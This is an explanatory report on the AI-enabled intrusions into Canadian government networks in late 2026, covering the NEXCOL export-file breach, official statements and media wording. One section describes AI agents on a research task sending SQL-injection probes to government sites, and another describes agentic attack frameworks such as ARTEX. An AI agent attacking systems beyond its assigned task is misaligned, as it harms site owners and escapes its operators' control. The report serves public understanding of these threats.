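# How AI was used in the attacks on Canadian government networks, November and December 2026

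## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

On 30 November 2026 the Government of Canada announced that it had detected unauthorized activity in its computer networks. The activity appeared to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools, meaning attack software that relies on an AI model for some of its functions. The only confirmed loss of data was from New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), the web system companies use to apply for permits to export arms and other controlled goods. That breach affected about 125,000 documents and about 4,600 people and organisations.

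Officials have said little more than that about AI's role in the intrusion. In the days that followed, they did not name the tool or say which step of the break-in it was used for. *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada* (Trinh, CTV News, 5 December 2026) named neither the tool nor the attacker.

The Office of the Chief Information Officer, part of the Treasury Board Secretariat, represents the whole government when a cyber incident threatens its programs and services. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, runs NEXCOL. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, helps defend federal networks and publishes threat warnings. The Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 incidents in fiscal 2025-26, up from 2,561 the year before (Wilson, 2026,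 *Federal cyberattack disrupts military hiring, exposes export files*). Nobody has published an official count of attacks in Canada that involved AI.

### The sequence of events

The exact start date is unclear. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) gives the timing only as "over the course of the past several weeks", which would put the first detections in November or perhaps late October. On 1 December, reporters pressed Defence Minister David McGuinty for dates, and he said he was not in a position to give any (Caruso-Moro, 2026, *Canada targeted in cyberattack, PM Carney says some data compromised*).

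The first firm date is Wednesday 25 November, when Global Affairs Canada "became aware" of the NEXCOL breach, in the words of Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach*, 2026). Anand said officials found the breach after detecting the wider unauthorized activity. The department kept the system offline while it added protections and tested them, and it restored all services on Saturday 28 November.

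Some outlets have since reported the date the breach was discovered as the date it happened. Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026), for instance, states that the breach "occurred" on 25 November. Officials have not said when the attackers got into NEXCOL.

The government disclosed the activity in two statements on the evening of Monday 30 November. The first, from the chief information officer's office, described the activity in general terms and warned that some public websites might go offline while staff applied security patches (software updates that close known flaws). The Canadian Press' *Federal government detects potential AI-powered cyberthreat* (2026) noted that night that the office did not say which systems the activity had touched or whether any data had got out. Anand's statement, shortly after, named NEXCOL. She had not told her officials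 to contact affected users until that day, five days after the discovery.

On Tuesday morning, 1 December, Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed "some data compromise" without saying whose data or what kind. McGuinty said the activity had affected "a few" departments, including his own, and refused to say whether it had exposed Canadians' personal information. Later that day, Anand released the figures for documents and people (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026, *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*).

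The department's statement giving those figures came out on Tuesday 1 December, though two news agencies date it to Wednesday. CTV News had the numbers in a story it updated at 6:33 p.m. on Tuesday, and The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026) also gives Tuesday as the date. *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, carries the department's wording but dates the statement to Wednesday 2 December. Xinhua also gives Wednesday, but its story matches the IANS one almost word for word, so the two hardly count as independent sources.

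The figure of 4,600 is provisional, since the department introduced it with the words "At this point". The department also said the breach had "affected" the documents, which could mean that someone either opened them or copied them. Trinh writes that the 4,600 had data stolen, and Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) attributes the same claim to the defence minister, so "affected" probably means that data was stolen.

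On Thursday 3 December, the Cyber Centre said it knew of no incident in which information was compromised other than the "serious breach" of export control data.

The NEXCOL discovery and the first disclosure both happened in November, and officials have not dated any of the hostile activity to December. People often date the attacks to December because the confirmation of lost data, the document count and much of the news coverage came that month. The government's web page for Anand's statement also has two dates, 30 November at the top and 1 December at the bottom.

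Some earlier episodes could be confused with these events. On 29 September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026). In early October Transluce, an AI research organisation, warned Canada of what looked like an attempt by an AI system to break into Library and Archives Canada, according to Riehl's *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada’s military export system, government says* (2026). A couple of weeks later the government shut down some websites to patch two flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. Neither of the 30 November statements connects these episodes to the November activity.

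### What the export files hold

A company that wants to sell military goods abroad has to tell the government a good deal about the sale. Trinh lists arms, ammunition, armoured vehicles and surveillance aircraft among the goods that firms seek permits for through NEXCOL, and Riehl adds that the portal handles import permits too. Al Vigier, who runs Caseway, an AI automation company with military contracts, told CTV News that an application shows what a firm is exporting, who is buying it, who will finally use it and where it is going. For a defence company, he said, that amounts to the whole product line and customer list in one place. (His own company had not received a breach notice.)

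Although each permit describes a single sale, thousands of them together show which Canadian firms supply which foreign forces. The head of a robotics company, whom CTV News did not name, said a capable foreign intelligence service could use the files to build a fairly detailed picture of Canada's defence industry, including abilities that firms have never made public. He also said that more than half of Canadian defence exports go to the United States, so the files may expose American customers as well. According to Wilson, Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cyber security at the University of Guelph, called the data "a map for spies" in remarks to CBC News.

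Vigier and Dehghantanha both also expect attackers to use the data for phishing, a more ordinary danger in which they pose as a trusted contact to get someone's password or payment details. An email that quotes a real application number, customer and product is very easy to trust.

### Which services went offline

Besides NEXCOL, two shutdowns are on record, both at the Department of National Defence. The department told CBC News that it had spotted suspicious activity and taken down a web page as a precaution on 25 November, the same day the foreign ministry learned of the NEXCOL breach. The other shutdown, of the Canadian Armed Forces recruitment portal, left would-be recruits unable to start an application online. Wilson notes that it came during a hiring push after years of personnel shortages.

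Wilson, writing on 2 December, treated the recruitment portal as a second site of the breach because McGuinty had confirmed that the attack hit it. A day later the Cyber Centre described the portal's shutdown as a precaution prompted by suspicious activity, and said no data was lost. Both accounts can be true if defenders took the site offline before an intruder got anywhere useful, but officials have not said how far the intruder got. The outage is therefore weak evidence of a second successful break-in.

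The chief information officer's office did not list any other sites. Carney explained the suspensions by saying that defenders now have to act much faster than they used to.

### What remains undisclosed

The government has not said who the attackers were or how they got in. Its emphasis on security patches hints at a software flaw, but officials have not named one, and organisations under attack often patch everything they can, however the attackers got in. Beyond NEXCOL and the two National Defence sites, officials have not listed the affected systems, and McGuinty said only that there were "a few" departments. Whether one group or several was behind the activity is also unclear. The government did not connect the activity to attacks that Britain and the European Commission had disclosed the same month, according to the wire story in ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted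 cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026).

### The stages of an intrusion

"AI was used in the attack" could mean a great many things, because an intrusion is a chain of steps and AI might help with any of them. Suppose a small town runs a website for booking campsites, and someone wants the records of everyone who has booked. (The town is invented.) The attack might go like this:

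1. Finding targets. The attacker scans thousands of websites for an outdated piece of booking software with a known flaw, and the town's site turns up.
2. Getting in. The attacker sends the site a specially built request that exploits the flaw, and can now run commands on the town's web server.
3. Exploring the network. From that server the attacker looks around, reads settings files and works out that the bookings sit in a database on another machine.
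4. Gaining wider access. One of the files contains an administrator's password. With it, the attacker logs in to the database with full rights.
5. Taking data. The attacker copies the records to a computer outside the town's network.

An AI model could have written only the request in step 2, or it could have carried out all five steps unsupervised. The town would lose the same records either way, so the size of a loss is a poor guide to how much the AI did.

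### Automation, AI-enabled tools and AI agents

Attackers automated their work long before they had language models. Ordinary automation means scripts and scanners that repeat fixed steps. A script can send the same request to ten thousand booking sites overnight, but if a town has moved its login page, the script fails there and goes on to the next site.

An AI-enabled tool uses a model for some of the work. In the campsite case, the model might read the error message, infer that the login page has moved, and rewrite the request accordingly. A person may still choose the target and decide what to do after getting in.

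An AI agent, or "agentic AI", is a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. Here the attacker types in a goal such as "get the booking records". The agent picks a step, runs it, reads the result and picks the next one. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries something else.

An AI-enabled tool can also be an agent. ARTEX, for example, is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Such software is called an offensive security tool, and criminals and spies can use it as easily as testers can. Markovic (2026), in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, describes ARTEX as driven by a language model and able to run attacks largely on its own, so it fits both terms. Canadian officials used the phrase "AI-enabled tools",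 which is broad enough to cover both ARTEX and a scanner that uses a model for only one stage.

### Who did it, and with what

Attribution means saying which person, group or state carried out an attack. Security agencies call that party the threat actor. Whether the attacker used AI is a separate question, and investigators can answer either one without the other. They might find traces of a particular tool in a server's logs without learning who used it, or identify the attacker through other intelligence without learning what software they ran.

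Markovic reports that Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and hackers linked to North Korea using ARTEX. Its code is open, so many other people can get it too. Even if the Canadian government found ARTEX in its logs, there would still be many suspects.

Canadian ministers have been guarded about who carried out the attacks. McGuinty said on 2 December that he was "not in a position to offer any insight" into where they came from, and that CSE might be limited in what it could say publicly. Carney said the next day that it was possible to "narrow the field of state and non-state actors", and that Canada had offensive cyber capabilities it would use if appropriate, which would require identifying the attacker. The robotics executive who spoke to CTV News believes Russia was responsible, with Canada's support for Ukraine as a possible motive. Trinh reports no technical evidence for this,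 and the use of AI in the attacks does not indicate that Russia was behind them.

Public statements sometimes blur the two questions. When Bell Canada, the telecommunications company, confirmed a breach of its own systems on 17 November, it blamed an "agentic threat actor", as quoted by Xinhua. The phrase could mean people who used an AI agent or the agent itself.

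## What Canadian officials said about AI's part in the attacks

Canadian officials linked AI to the November activity in one hedged sentence, and the foreign minister repeated its key phrase that evening. Almost everything else they said about AI was about attack tools in general or a separate episode in May and June. In the statements in the table, officials did not identify a tool, a person or group behind the attacks, or the stage of the intrusion where AI helped.

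| Date (2026) | Speaker | What they said about AI | About the November activity? | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Cyber Centre | "Suspected AI agent activity" aimed at public websites | No | Outside reports |
| 30 November | Office of the Chief Information Officer | The activity "appears" to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools | Yes | None |
| 30 November | The same office, later in the same statement | Such tools can link and repeat stages of an attack, and AI helps attackers find known weaknesses faster | No, about tools in general | Cyber Centre advisory |
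| 30 November | Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand | The same "appears" phrase | Yes | None |
| 1 December | Prime Minister Mark Carney | Defenders now have to act much faster | Indirectly | None |
| 2 December | Scott Jones, head of CSE | AI will help automate attacks, and it helps defenders too | No, about AI in general | None |

### The September statement

On the evening of 29 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it was aware of reports of suspicious activity, "including suspected AI agent activity", aimed at public websites such as the government's. It said it had no indication "at this time" that anyone had compromised government systems, and that it was assessing the reports with other parts of government. It added that government websites receive automated and possibly malicious requests all the time, and that these do not in themselves mean a break-in. The statement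 did not say who had made the reports or which website they concerned.

They came from Transluce, the AI research organisation. According to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), Transluce told the Canadian government on Monday 28 September, the Cyber Centre responded on the Tuesday, and Transluce went public on the Wednesday. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) gives the same dates. (Riehl's article on the November attacks puts the warning in early October, which is a few days too late.)

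The evidence was in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive with a feature that fetches pages on request. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents had been using this feature to send requests to other sites and collect the responses. On 28 May and 9 June, the archive captured 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, all associated with an effort to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Most were ordinary searches, but 13 carried attack payloads, text written to probe the site for a weakness. These attempts apparently failed.

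The best evidence that an AI agent sent the Canadian requests comes from a similar episode in the United States, which Cable and colleagues describe alongside the Canadian one. On 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. At one point they tried a basic SQL injection, which inserts database code into an ordinary query in the hope that the site will run it. They added a condition that is always true (1=1), which can switch off a filter on a badly protected site. In the 40 seconds before that, they had tried 0, -1, 999 and a blank as the state's ID number.

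The data the agents were looking for matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI systems find obscure facts online. The question asked which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai". Cable and colleagues conclude that the agents had probably been given a research question to answer and had not been told to hack anything.

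They "do not confidently attribute" the Canadian requests to agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but they note the same tactics as in earlier cases that they did attribute to OpenAI: use of the archive, a persistent search for obscure records, and probing for weaknesses. OpenAI told Reuters that it was reviewing the findings and had given an initial briefing to the Canadian officials conducting their own review.

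It was plausible by then that an agent could go astray like this. Google, Anthropic and Meta had all said that agents running on their models had carried out cyberattacks, according to Riehl's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026).

The September episode is weak evidence about what happened in November, though. The agents at Library and Archives Canada seem to have been looking for public records and become too aggressive about it, and Cable and colleagues found no case in their data where agents obtained anything that was not already public. In November the government blamed "malicious cyber threat actors" for activity it had detected inside its own networks, whereas in September it was responding to outsiders who had found requests more than three months old.

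Cable and colleagues published the requests from the September case, with times and query text, so anyone who doubts that an agent sent them can look for another explanation. The Canadian government has published nothing comparable about the November activity.

### The Chief Information Officer's statement

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the main statement on the evening of 30 November. It has five short paragraphs, and AI comes up in the first and the fourth.

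According to the opening sentence, the government detected unauthorized activity in its networks, and malicious actors "using AI-enabled tools" appear to be behind it. Only the detection is stated firmly. The word "appears" qualifies both the claim that malicious actors were responsible and the claim that they used AI.

"Using" is vague too, since it could mean anything from one request written by a model to an agent carrying out the whole operation. The sentence also groups several weeks of activity together, so AI could have played a part in all of it or only in one episode that investigators happened to understand better than the rest.

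In the second sentence, officials said that other organisations in Canada and around the world had detected "similar incidents", but not what made them similar. This similarity may be a clue to how officials reached their judgement. If investigators elsewhere had already linked a certain pattern of activity to an AI-enabled tool, Canadian analysts could have recognised the same pattern in their own logs. But this is a guess. They might instead have found traces of a known tool on a server, an AI company might have told them about a customer's account, or the activity might simply have looked too fast for a person. A copy of the tool or a company's account records would be strong evidence, but speed alone would be weak evidence because ordinary scripts are also fast.

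The second paragraph warns of web pages being taken offline for patching. This is the only technical detail in the statement that clearly concerns the incident, and it describes the defence.

The third paragraph says the investigation is continuing and that departments will notify anyone whose information the activity has affected.

The fourth paragraph returns to AI, but with a general claim that more threat actors are using "automated and AI-enabled tools". It attributes this claim to the Cyber Centre and links to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). That advisory is dated 21 November, four days before Global Affairs Canada learned of the NEXCOL breach, so it cannot contain findings from the breach investigation. The government had probably begun to see the wider activity by then, and the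 Cyber Centre may have had it in mind when writing the advisory.

In its most specific description of what AI does, the statement says that the tools "can link, automate and repeat multiple stages of an attack across many targets". This is a claim about capability, and the statement does not say that anyone saw it happen in Canada's networks. The claim also covers automated tools as well as AI-enabled ones. Ordinary scripts can already automate and repeat stages, so AI probably adds most to the linking, which requires reading the result of one step and deciding on the next.

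The paragraph ends with the statement that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities are "well known", and that AI helps attackers find and use them more quickly, which leaves organisations less time to respond. This statement is about threat actors in general and doesn't describe how anyone got into a Canadian system. It could easily be misread to mean that attackers used AI to find a hole the government knew about and had not yet closed. That may be true, and the earlier mention of patches is consistent with it, but the statement doesn't confirm it.

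The statement does not name any tools. It links to an advisory that lists three, ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, but the link is not evidence that any of them was used on Canada.

The fifth paragraph praises the Cyber Centre's "robust, layered" security measures and its "world-class" tools for detecting and blocking malicious activity. The same paragraph appeared word for word in the September statement, so it is not evidence of how the defences performed in November.

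### Anand's statement

Anand's statement on the NEXCOL breach, which Global Affairs Canada published the same evening, repeats the chief information officer's phrase about AI word for word, including "appears", and links to his office's statement. It adds no detail about what the AI did.

She said officials uncovered the breach "following" the detection of unauthorized activity in government networks, then described that activity as the apparent work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. Her description of AI use applied to the wider activity, and she did not explicitly say that whoever took the export files used AI.

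The breach was probably part of the wider activity, since officials found it while following up on that activity, and journalists have reported it that way. But investigators who search a network after one intrusion sometimes find an older one, and nothing in Anand's statement rules that out. The link between AI and the only confirmed loss of data is therefore less certain than the headlines suggest.

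### What Carney said

When Carney spoke to reporters on 1 December, his main point about the nature of the threat was speed. A video headline that the broadcaster CP24 ran alongside The Canadian Press' *'We are not doomed'* (2026) quotes him as saying the "speed with which you have to act is much faster".

Carney gave this as his reason for taking services offline, so it bears on the incident. It is similar to the last line of the chief information officer's fourth paragraph, about organisations having less time to respond. His remark could mean that defenders had to hurry because an AI agent was already moving through the network, or because attackers in general now exploit new flaws within hours.

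The next day he said the coming six months would be "essential" to how well the leading AI countries bring together safety measures, and that Canada would work through the G7, the G20 and other coalitions. He had already proposed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI.

### What Jones said

Scott Jones has run CSE, which includes the Cyber Centre, since October, so he is better placed than any minister to know how investigators reached their view. He was due to appear before the House of Commons defence committee on 26 November, the day after Global Affairs Canada learned of the breach and four days before the public did.

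*'We are not doomed'* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports on a speech Jones gave the following week. A photograph with the story shows him preparing to appear at the committee, but the story does not quote anything he told MPs there. The government had not yet disclosed the activity when he appeared. The committee's transcript should show whether anyone asked him about AI-enabled attacks and how he answered.

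Jones gave the speech on Wednesday 2 December at InCyber, a cyber security conference in Ottawa. He said that "artificial intelligence will aid in the automation of attacks" and will help cyber criminals, but that it can also help defenders. "Software today is more secure than it was yesterday," he said. He said people will have to get used to digital disruptions, which he compared to a highway accident that backs up traffic, and that the situation was not a crisis or a reason to panic.

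These are claims about where the technology is heading. In the remarks Karadeglija quotes, Jones did not say what AI had done in the federal networks. His speech was on the conference programme before the story broke, so the omission may not have been evasion. *Bosses must treat digital breaches as more than tech issues* (Reevely, 2026) describes much of the speech as advice to senior managers to have a recovery plan, rehearse it under stress, and not leave security to the IT department. Jones's examples were recent outages at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, both caused by botched upgrades rather than attackers.

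Defence Minister David McGuinty also took questions that day. He said the attack was under control and that CSE was installing patches and working with Canadian and foreign partners. In his reported answers, he added nothing about AI.

### Why officials may have said so little

McGuinty gave one reason when he said CSE might be limited in what it could say publicly. The chief information officer said in a statement that the government "continues to actively investigate", which is a second possible reason, although the statement does not present it as one. Any other account of the officials' motives is inference.

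The simplest possibility is that officials didn't know much yet. A careful analyst would write "appears" after seeing signs of an AI-enabled tool without having recovered the tool itself. Logs from a government server record what arrived and when, but they may not show what software sent it or how much a person was steering that software.

CSE may also have wanted to protect its methods, because attackers who learned how it recognised an AI-enabled tool could change whatever gave them away. Some of the information might have come from a foreign agency or an AI company that did not want it published. McGuinty publicly mentioned partners, but nobody has said that a partner supplied evidence about AI. There was also reason not to name a flaw while staff were still installing patches on 2 December, since doing so would have pointed other attackers towards it.

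A less flattering explanation is embarrassment. If the attackers used a known flaw with an available patch, a full account would show that the government had been slow to apply it. Talk of AI makes a break-in sound harder to prevent. The government's statement also links to a direction on federal "Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Era", so it had already told departments to prepare for this kind of threat.

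There is no direct evidence that embarrassment shaped what officials said, and some of their conduct suggests it did not. The government named the breached system on the first evening and gave figures the next day. It also volunteered that attackers often rely on well-known vulnerabilities, which officials would be unlikely to mention if they wanted to avoid questions about unpatched software.

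## What The Logic and other news organisations reported

Journalists added very little to what officials said about AI's part in the intrusion. They took the claim that AI was involved from the government's two statements of 30 November, and their stories differ mainly in how they treated the word "appears".

### The Logic's briefing

On 1 December, The Logic, a Canadian business and technology newsroom, published *AI-assisted cyberattacks hit Canadian government networks* (Reevely, 2026), which summarises the announcement in under 140 words. Reevely links to four government documents and cites no interviews, unnamed sources or forensic evidence from logs or machines. His briefing summarises the public record, so it isn't separate evidence that attackers used AI.

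The first of its two paragraphs covers the incident. Reevely writes, citing the chief information officer, that the government might have to take down websites to apply "new defences against hackers using AI tools", after defenders noticed unauthorized activity over several weeks. He then cites Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand as the source for "at least one breach", which affected the permit system for controlled goods. The page was last updated shortly after 1 p.m. in Ottawa, before Anand released the counts of documents and people.

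The second paragraph, labelled "Talking point", is background. It links to the Cyber Centre's September statement on suspected AI agents and its November advisory on attack tools, and names ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI as popular examples. Reevely does not say that anyone used these tools against Canada, but someone skimming the briefing could easily think they were suspected of being used in the attacks.

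Reevely ends by noting that language models can write and debug code, and that people can easily turn those skills to finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Debugging means finding where a program does something its author didn't intend, and many security flaws are mistakes of that sort. On the invented town's campsite website, for example, a model might notice that the booking form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. It could then write either a fix or a request that exploits the mistake. For the point about misusing these skills, Reevely links to an earlier feature in The Logic about Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. This is the briefing's only link to a source outside government, and it supports a claim about models in general.

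Reevely's later article for The Logic, about Scott Jones's 2 December speech, does not help establish what AI did in the federal networks.

### How the briefing's wording differs from its sources

The briefing's headline states as fact that "AI-assisted cyberattacks" hit the networks. Officials had said only that the activity "appears" to be the work of malicious actors using AI-enabled tools. The plural "cyberattacks" is fair, since the chief information officer's statement also refers to "these attacks".

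The text of the briefing is more careful than the headline. Reevely writes that the new defences are against hackers using AI tools and that defenders had noticed unauthorized activity, but he never directly writes that the intruders used AI. He leaves the reader to connect the two. "New defences" is also a generous description of the security patches the government announced, which close flaws to everyone, whether or not they use AI.

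The bigger change is in Reevely's account of September, which says the Cyber Centre "warned" that AI agents "had been targeting" public sites, including the government's. The agency had only acknowledged outside reports of "suspected AI agent activity". Reevely's wording presents a suspicion as fact and attributes the outsiders' claim to the agency. The stronger claim may well be true, because the request records that Transluce published point to an agent, but the Cyber Centre's statement does not confirm it.

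Some of this is due to the two-paragraph format. Still, a reader who saw only the briefing would think the government was more certain about AI's role than it had said it was.

### How other outlets handled "appears"

Most of the early coverage came from news agencies, which sell their stories to other outlets. Editors at those outlets often write their own headlines, so the same text can run under a cautious headline on one site and a bold one on another.

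The headlines on three agencies' first stories expressed some doubt. The Associated Press (AP) headline on ABC News called the attack "suspected", and The Canadian Press headline called the threat "potential". The Agence France-Presse (AFP) headline in The New Indian Express, *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026), put "AI-enabled" in quotation marks.

The Straits Times ran Reuters' story under a headline with no hedge, *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). That headline is probably Reuters' own, because the same words appear in the web address of CP24's copy, *Canada detects unauthorized AI cyber intrusion across government networks* (2026). CP24's editors evidently wanted a stronger headline. The Irish Times ran a New York Times story as *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026), also without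 a hedge, though the New York Times may have used a different headline.

By Tuesday 1 December, the main news was that Prime Minister Mark Carney had confirmed that data had been compromised. Digital Journal ran AFP's new story as *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026), without the earlier quotation marks. AP and Bloomberg instead reported AI as part of Carney's warning about the future. ABC News ran AP's story as *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026), whose full headline also mentions a growing AI threat, and Claims Journal ran Bloomberg's as *Carney Warns AI Security Risk Will Grow After Canada Cyberattack* (2026).

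| Origin and date | Where it ran | AI in the headline | AI below the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, 30 November | ABC News | "suspected AI-assisted cyberattack" | activity "apparently involving" AI tools |
| Reuters, 30 November | The Straits Times | "AI-enabled cyber intrusion" | hackers who "appear to be using" AI-enabled tools |
| AFP, 30 November | The New Indian Express | 'AI-enabled', in quotation marks | "suspected of being carried out with the help of" AI |
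| The Canadian Press, 30 November | The Canadian Press | "potential AI-powered cyberthreat" | "may be the result of" actors using AI-assisted tools |
| The Logic, 1 December | Reevely | "AI-assisted cyberattacks" | defences against "hackers using AI tools" |
| The New York Times, 1 December | The Irish Times | "wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks" | hackers "apparently used AI tools" (photo caption) |
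| AFP, 1 December | Digital Journal | "AI-enabled hack" | "aided by artificial intelligence" (summary line) |
| AP, 1 December | ABC News | a growing threat | activity "appeared to involve" attackers using AI-enabled tools |
| Bloomberg, 1 December | Claims Journal | a risk that will grow | a breach Canada "says was conducted with the help of" such tools |

The wording below the headline was usually more cautious, but it didn't always express the same degree of doubt as the official sentence. The official sentence used "appears", which means that officials thought something was so, on the evidence they had. The Canadian Press story understated the government's confidence by using "may", which means only that it was possible.

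Other writers hedged on a different claim. The government applied "appears" to both the presence of malicious actors and their use of AI, whereas Reuters treated the hackers' involvement as certain and hedged only on their use of AI. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, ran Nichols' story under a headline saying that an AI-assisted attack "appears to have breached" the export system, although officials had confirmed the breach and hedged on the AI. Global News' *Carney says some Canadian data has been ‘compromised’ in AI cyberattacks* (2026) makes a similar mistake by putting quotation marks around the part Carney had confirmed.

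The photo caption in The Irish Times is a more serious case. According to the caption, Anand said hackers apparently used AI tools to breach the export permit system, which also covers nuclear reactors. That may be right, but in her written statement she linked AI to the wider activity in government networks and did not directly claim that it helped attackers get at the export files.

Some of the coverage describes AI itself as the intruder. CP24's headline refers to an "AI cyber intrusion", and the summary line on Caruso-Moro's story for CTV News attributes the lost data to "unauthorized apparent AI activity". The government blamed people or groups using AI-enabled tools. Readers could easily confuse the two, because the September episode seemed to involve AI agents that nobody had told to attack anything.

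### How the doubt faded

AFP's wording changed overnight from "suspected" to "aided by artificial intelligence". By 5 December Trinh was writing in CTV News that the government said it had contained "a cyberattack enabled by artificial intelligence". In the statements and remarks that these outlets quote, officials gave no new evidence about AI between these reports.

In the remarks that AP and Bloomberg quote, Carney confirmed the loss of data but not the use of AI. He told reporters on 1 December that "this type of threat" to national security would only increase "because of the developments in AI". That may have sounded like confirmation that the attackers used AI. He was placing the attack in a category that AI is making worse, which is consistent with their having used it but isn't a finding that they did. AFP's summary line describes a cyberattack aided by AI and ends with "Carney said",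 so it reads as if he had said that AI was involved.

The number of outlets that reported an AI attack is almost no evidence that there was one, because they were repeating the same official sentence, some more loosely than others.

### What reporters found for themselves

AP's two stories, the Reuters story, AFP's first story, Bloomberg's story and The Logic's briefing all rely on the government for their information about AI's role. None cites an unnamed official describing the tool or a security company that had seen the logs, or gives any other independent fact about how the attackers used AI. The reporters did add some details about the government's response.

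AP quoted Carney's remark about speed at greater length, which helps clarify it. He began with "vulnerabilities worldwide", which he said required "a series of patches and fixes", so he was explaining a rush to patch software everywhere. The remark is therefore poor evidence that an AI agent was moving quickly through Canada's networks while defenders tried to catch it.

Besides the two shutdowns at National Defence, Bloomberg reported an outage of My Service Canada Account, the website where residents look up pensions and other benefits. It was unavailable for four hours on Tuesday morning. The story does not give a cause, which could be a precautionary patch, an attack or an ordinary fault. Anand also told Bloomberg Television that the government still needed to identify "the actor behind these malign attacks".

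The same story quotes Energy Minister Tim Hodgson, who said AI was making threats "more challenging and potentially more dangerous" and called the contest with attackers a "game of cat and mouse". He was answering a general question about hacking on Friday 27 November, three days before the government disclosed the activity, so his comments do not describe this attack.

Trinh writes that the government issued patches to stop the intruder "from advancing further into the network". If that is correct, the attacker had got past the first system and was exploring the network or trying to gain wider access. But she does not attribute the claim to anyone, and even if true, it does not show whether a person or an AI model was doing this.

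Reuters added context from elsewhere. Security specialists had begun to speak of "Black October" after a run of large breaches that people attributed to AI tools. In the same month hackers stole US$6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP. (In the PHP case, the people Reuters describes using AI were the researchers who found the flaws.)

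This background makes the Canadian government's judgement more believable, since an attack in November 2026 was more likely to involve AI than one a few years earlier. It is also a reason for some caution, because analysts and editors who have spent weeks hearing about AI attacks will be quicker to see AI in the next one.

### What outside commentators said

People outside government commented mostly on the stolen files and what might happen next. Al Vigier of Caseway told Trinh that the phishing he expects would be "powered by AI". He was predicting a later attack, in which a model might use the stolen permit details to write thousands of convincing emails. He did not say how the attackers had got into NEXCOL, and nothing in the story suggests he had inside knowledge of the intrusion.

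The unnamed robotics executive in the same story called the episode a "cyber war" and was frustrated that the government did not seem to understand how AI had changed "the rules of engagement". He assumed that AI had played a role in the attacks but offered no evidence.

Below the Reuters story, CP24 linked to a CTV News article headlined "AI hack on Canadian archive is 'the world we live in now,' expert warns". That article is about the earlier requests to Library and Archives Canada, not the November attacks.

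None of these commentators disputes the AI label in the remarks quoted, so the stories include no official response on that point. The stories also don't establish whether AI explains the breach. An attacker with an AI-enabled tool still needs a flaw, a stolen password or some other way in. If NEXCOL had a known flaw that staff had not yet patched, someone with an ordinary script might also have got in, perhaps a few days later.

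## What Canada's cyber agency has found about AI attack tools

The official claims about AI are based on two technical documents that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published before the government disclosed the breach. Its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), issued on 25 October, covers agentic AI. The bulletin followed news that Storm-0940, a hacking group Microsoft links to China, had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The Centre's advisory on attack tools, issued on 21 November, covers more tools and includes findings about Canada.

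On 30 November, the government referred to tools that link, automate and repeat stages of an attack. The Cyber Centre had used nearly the same words in its bulletin five weeks earlier to explain what was new about Storm-0940's campaign. The government's wording therefore seems to come from a description of that earlier campaign, not from anything investigators saw in federal networks.

### The three tools

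ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI are penetration-testing programs that use a language model to do part of the tester's work. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the main US civilian cyber security agency, groups them with Cairn and HexStrike. CISA defines this category as attack software, driven by a language model, whose agents automate stages of an operation. The Cyber Centre contributed to the alert.

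ARTEX is the best documented of the three. An account called Autumn-27 released it in August on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). News reports have identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cyber security engineer. The developer has denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. On 8 October he posted a statement saying that malicious actors had abused it, and he stopped sharing the code publicly the same day. By then others had copied it more than 12,000 times. The FBI warned on 13 November that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition were still circulating.

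Lazzaroni (2026), in *ARTEX : enquête sur l'intelligence artificielle qui automatise les cyberattaques*, describes ARTEX as a platform that connects language models to security tools. The user supplies the model, which can be a well-known commercial one such as Claude or GPT. The FBI found that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. Greig quotes the bureau's explanation that these models are capable and fairly cheap, and that they show no obvious safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing.

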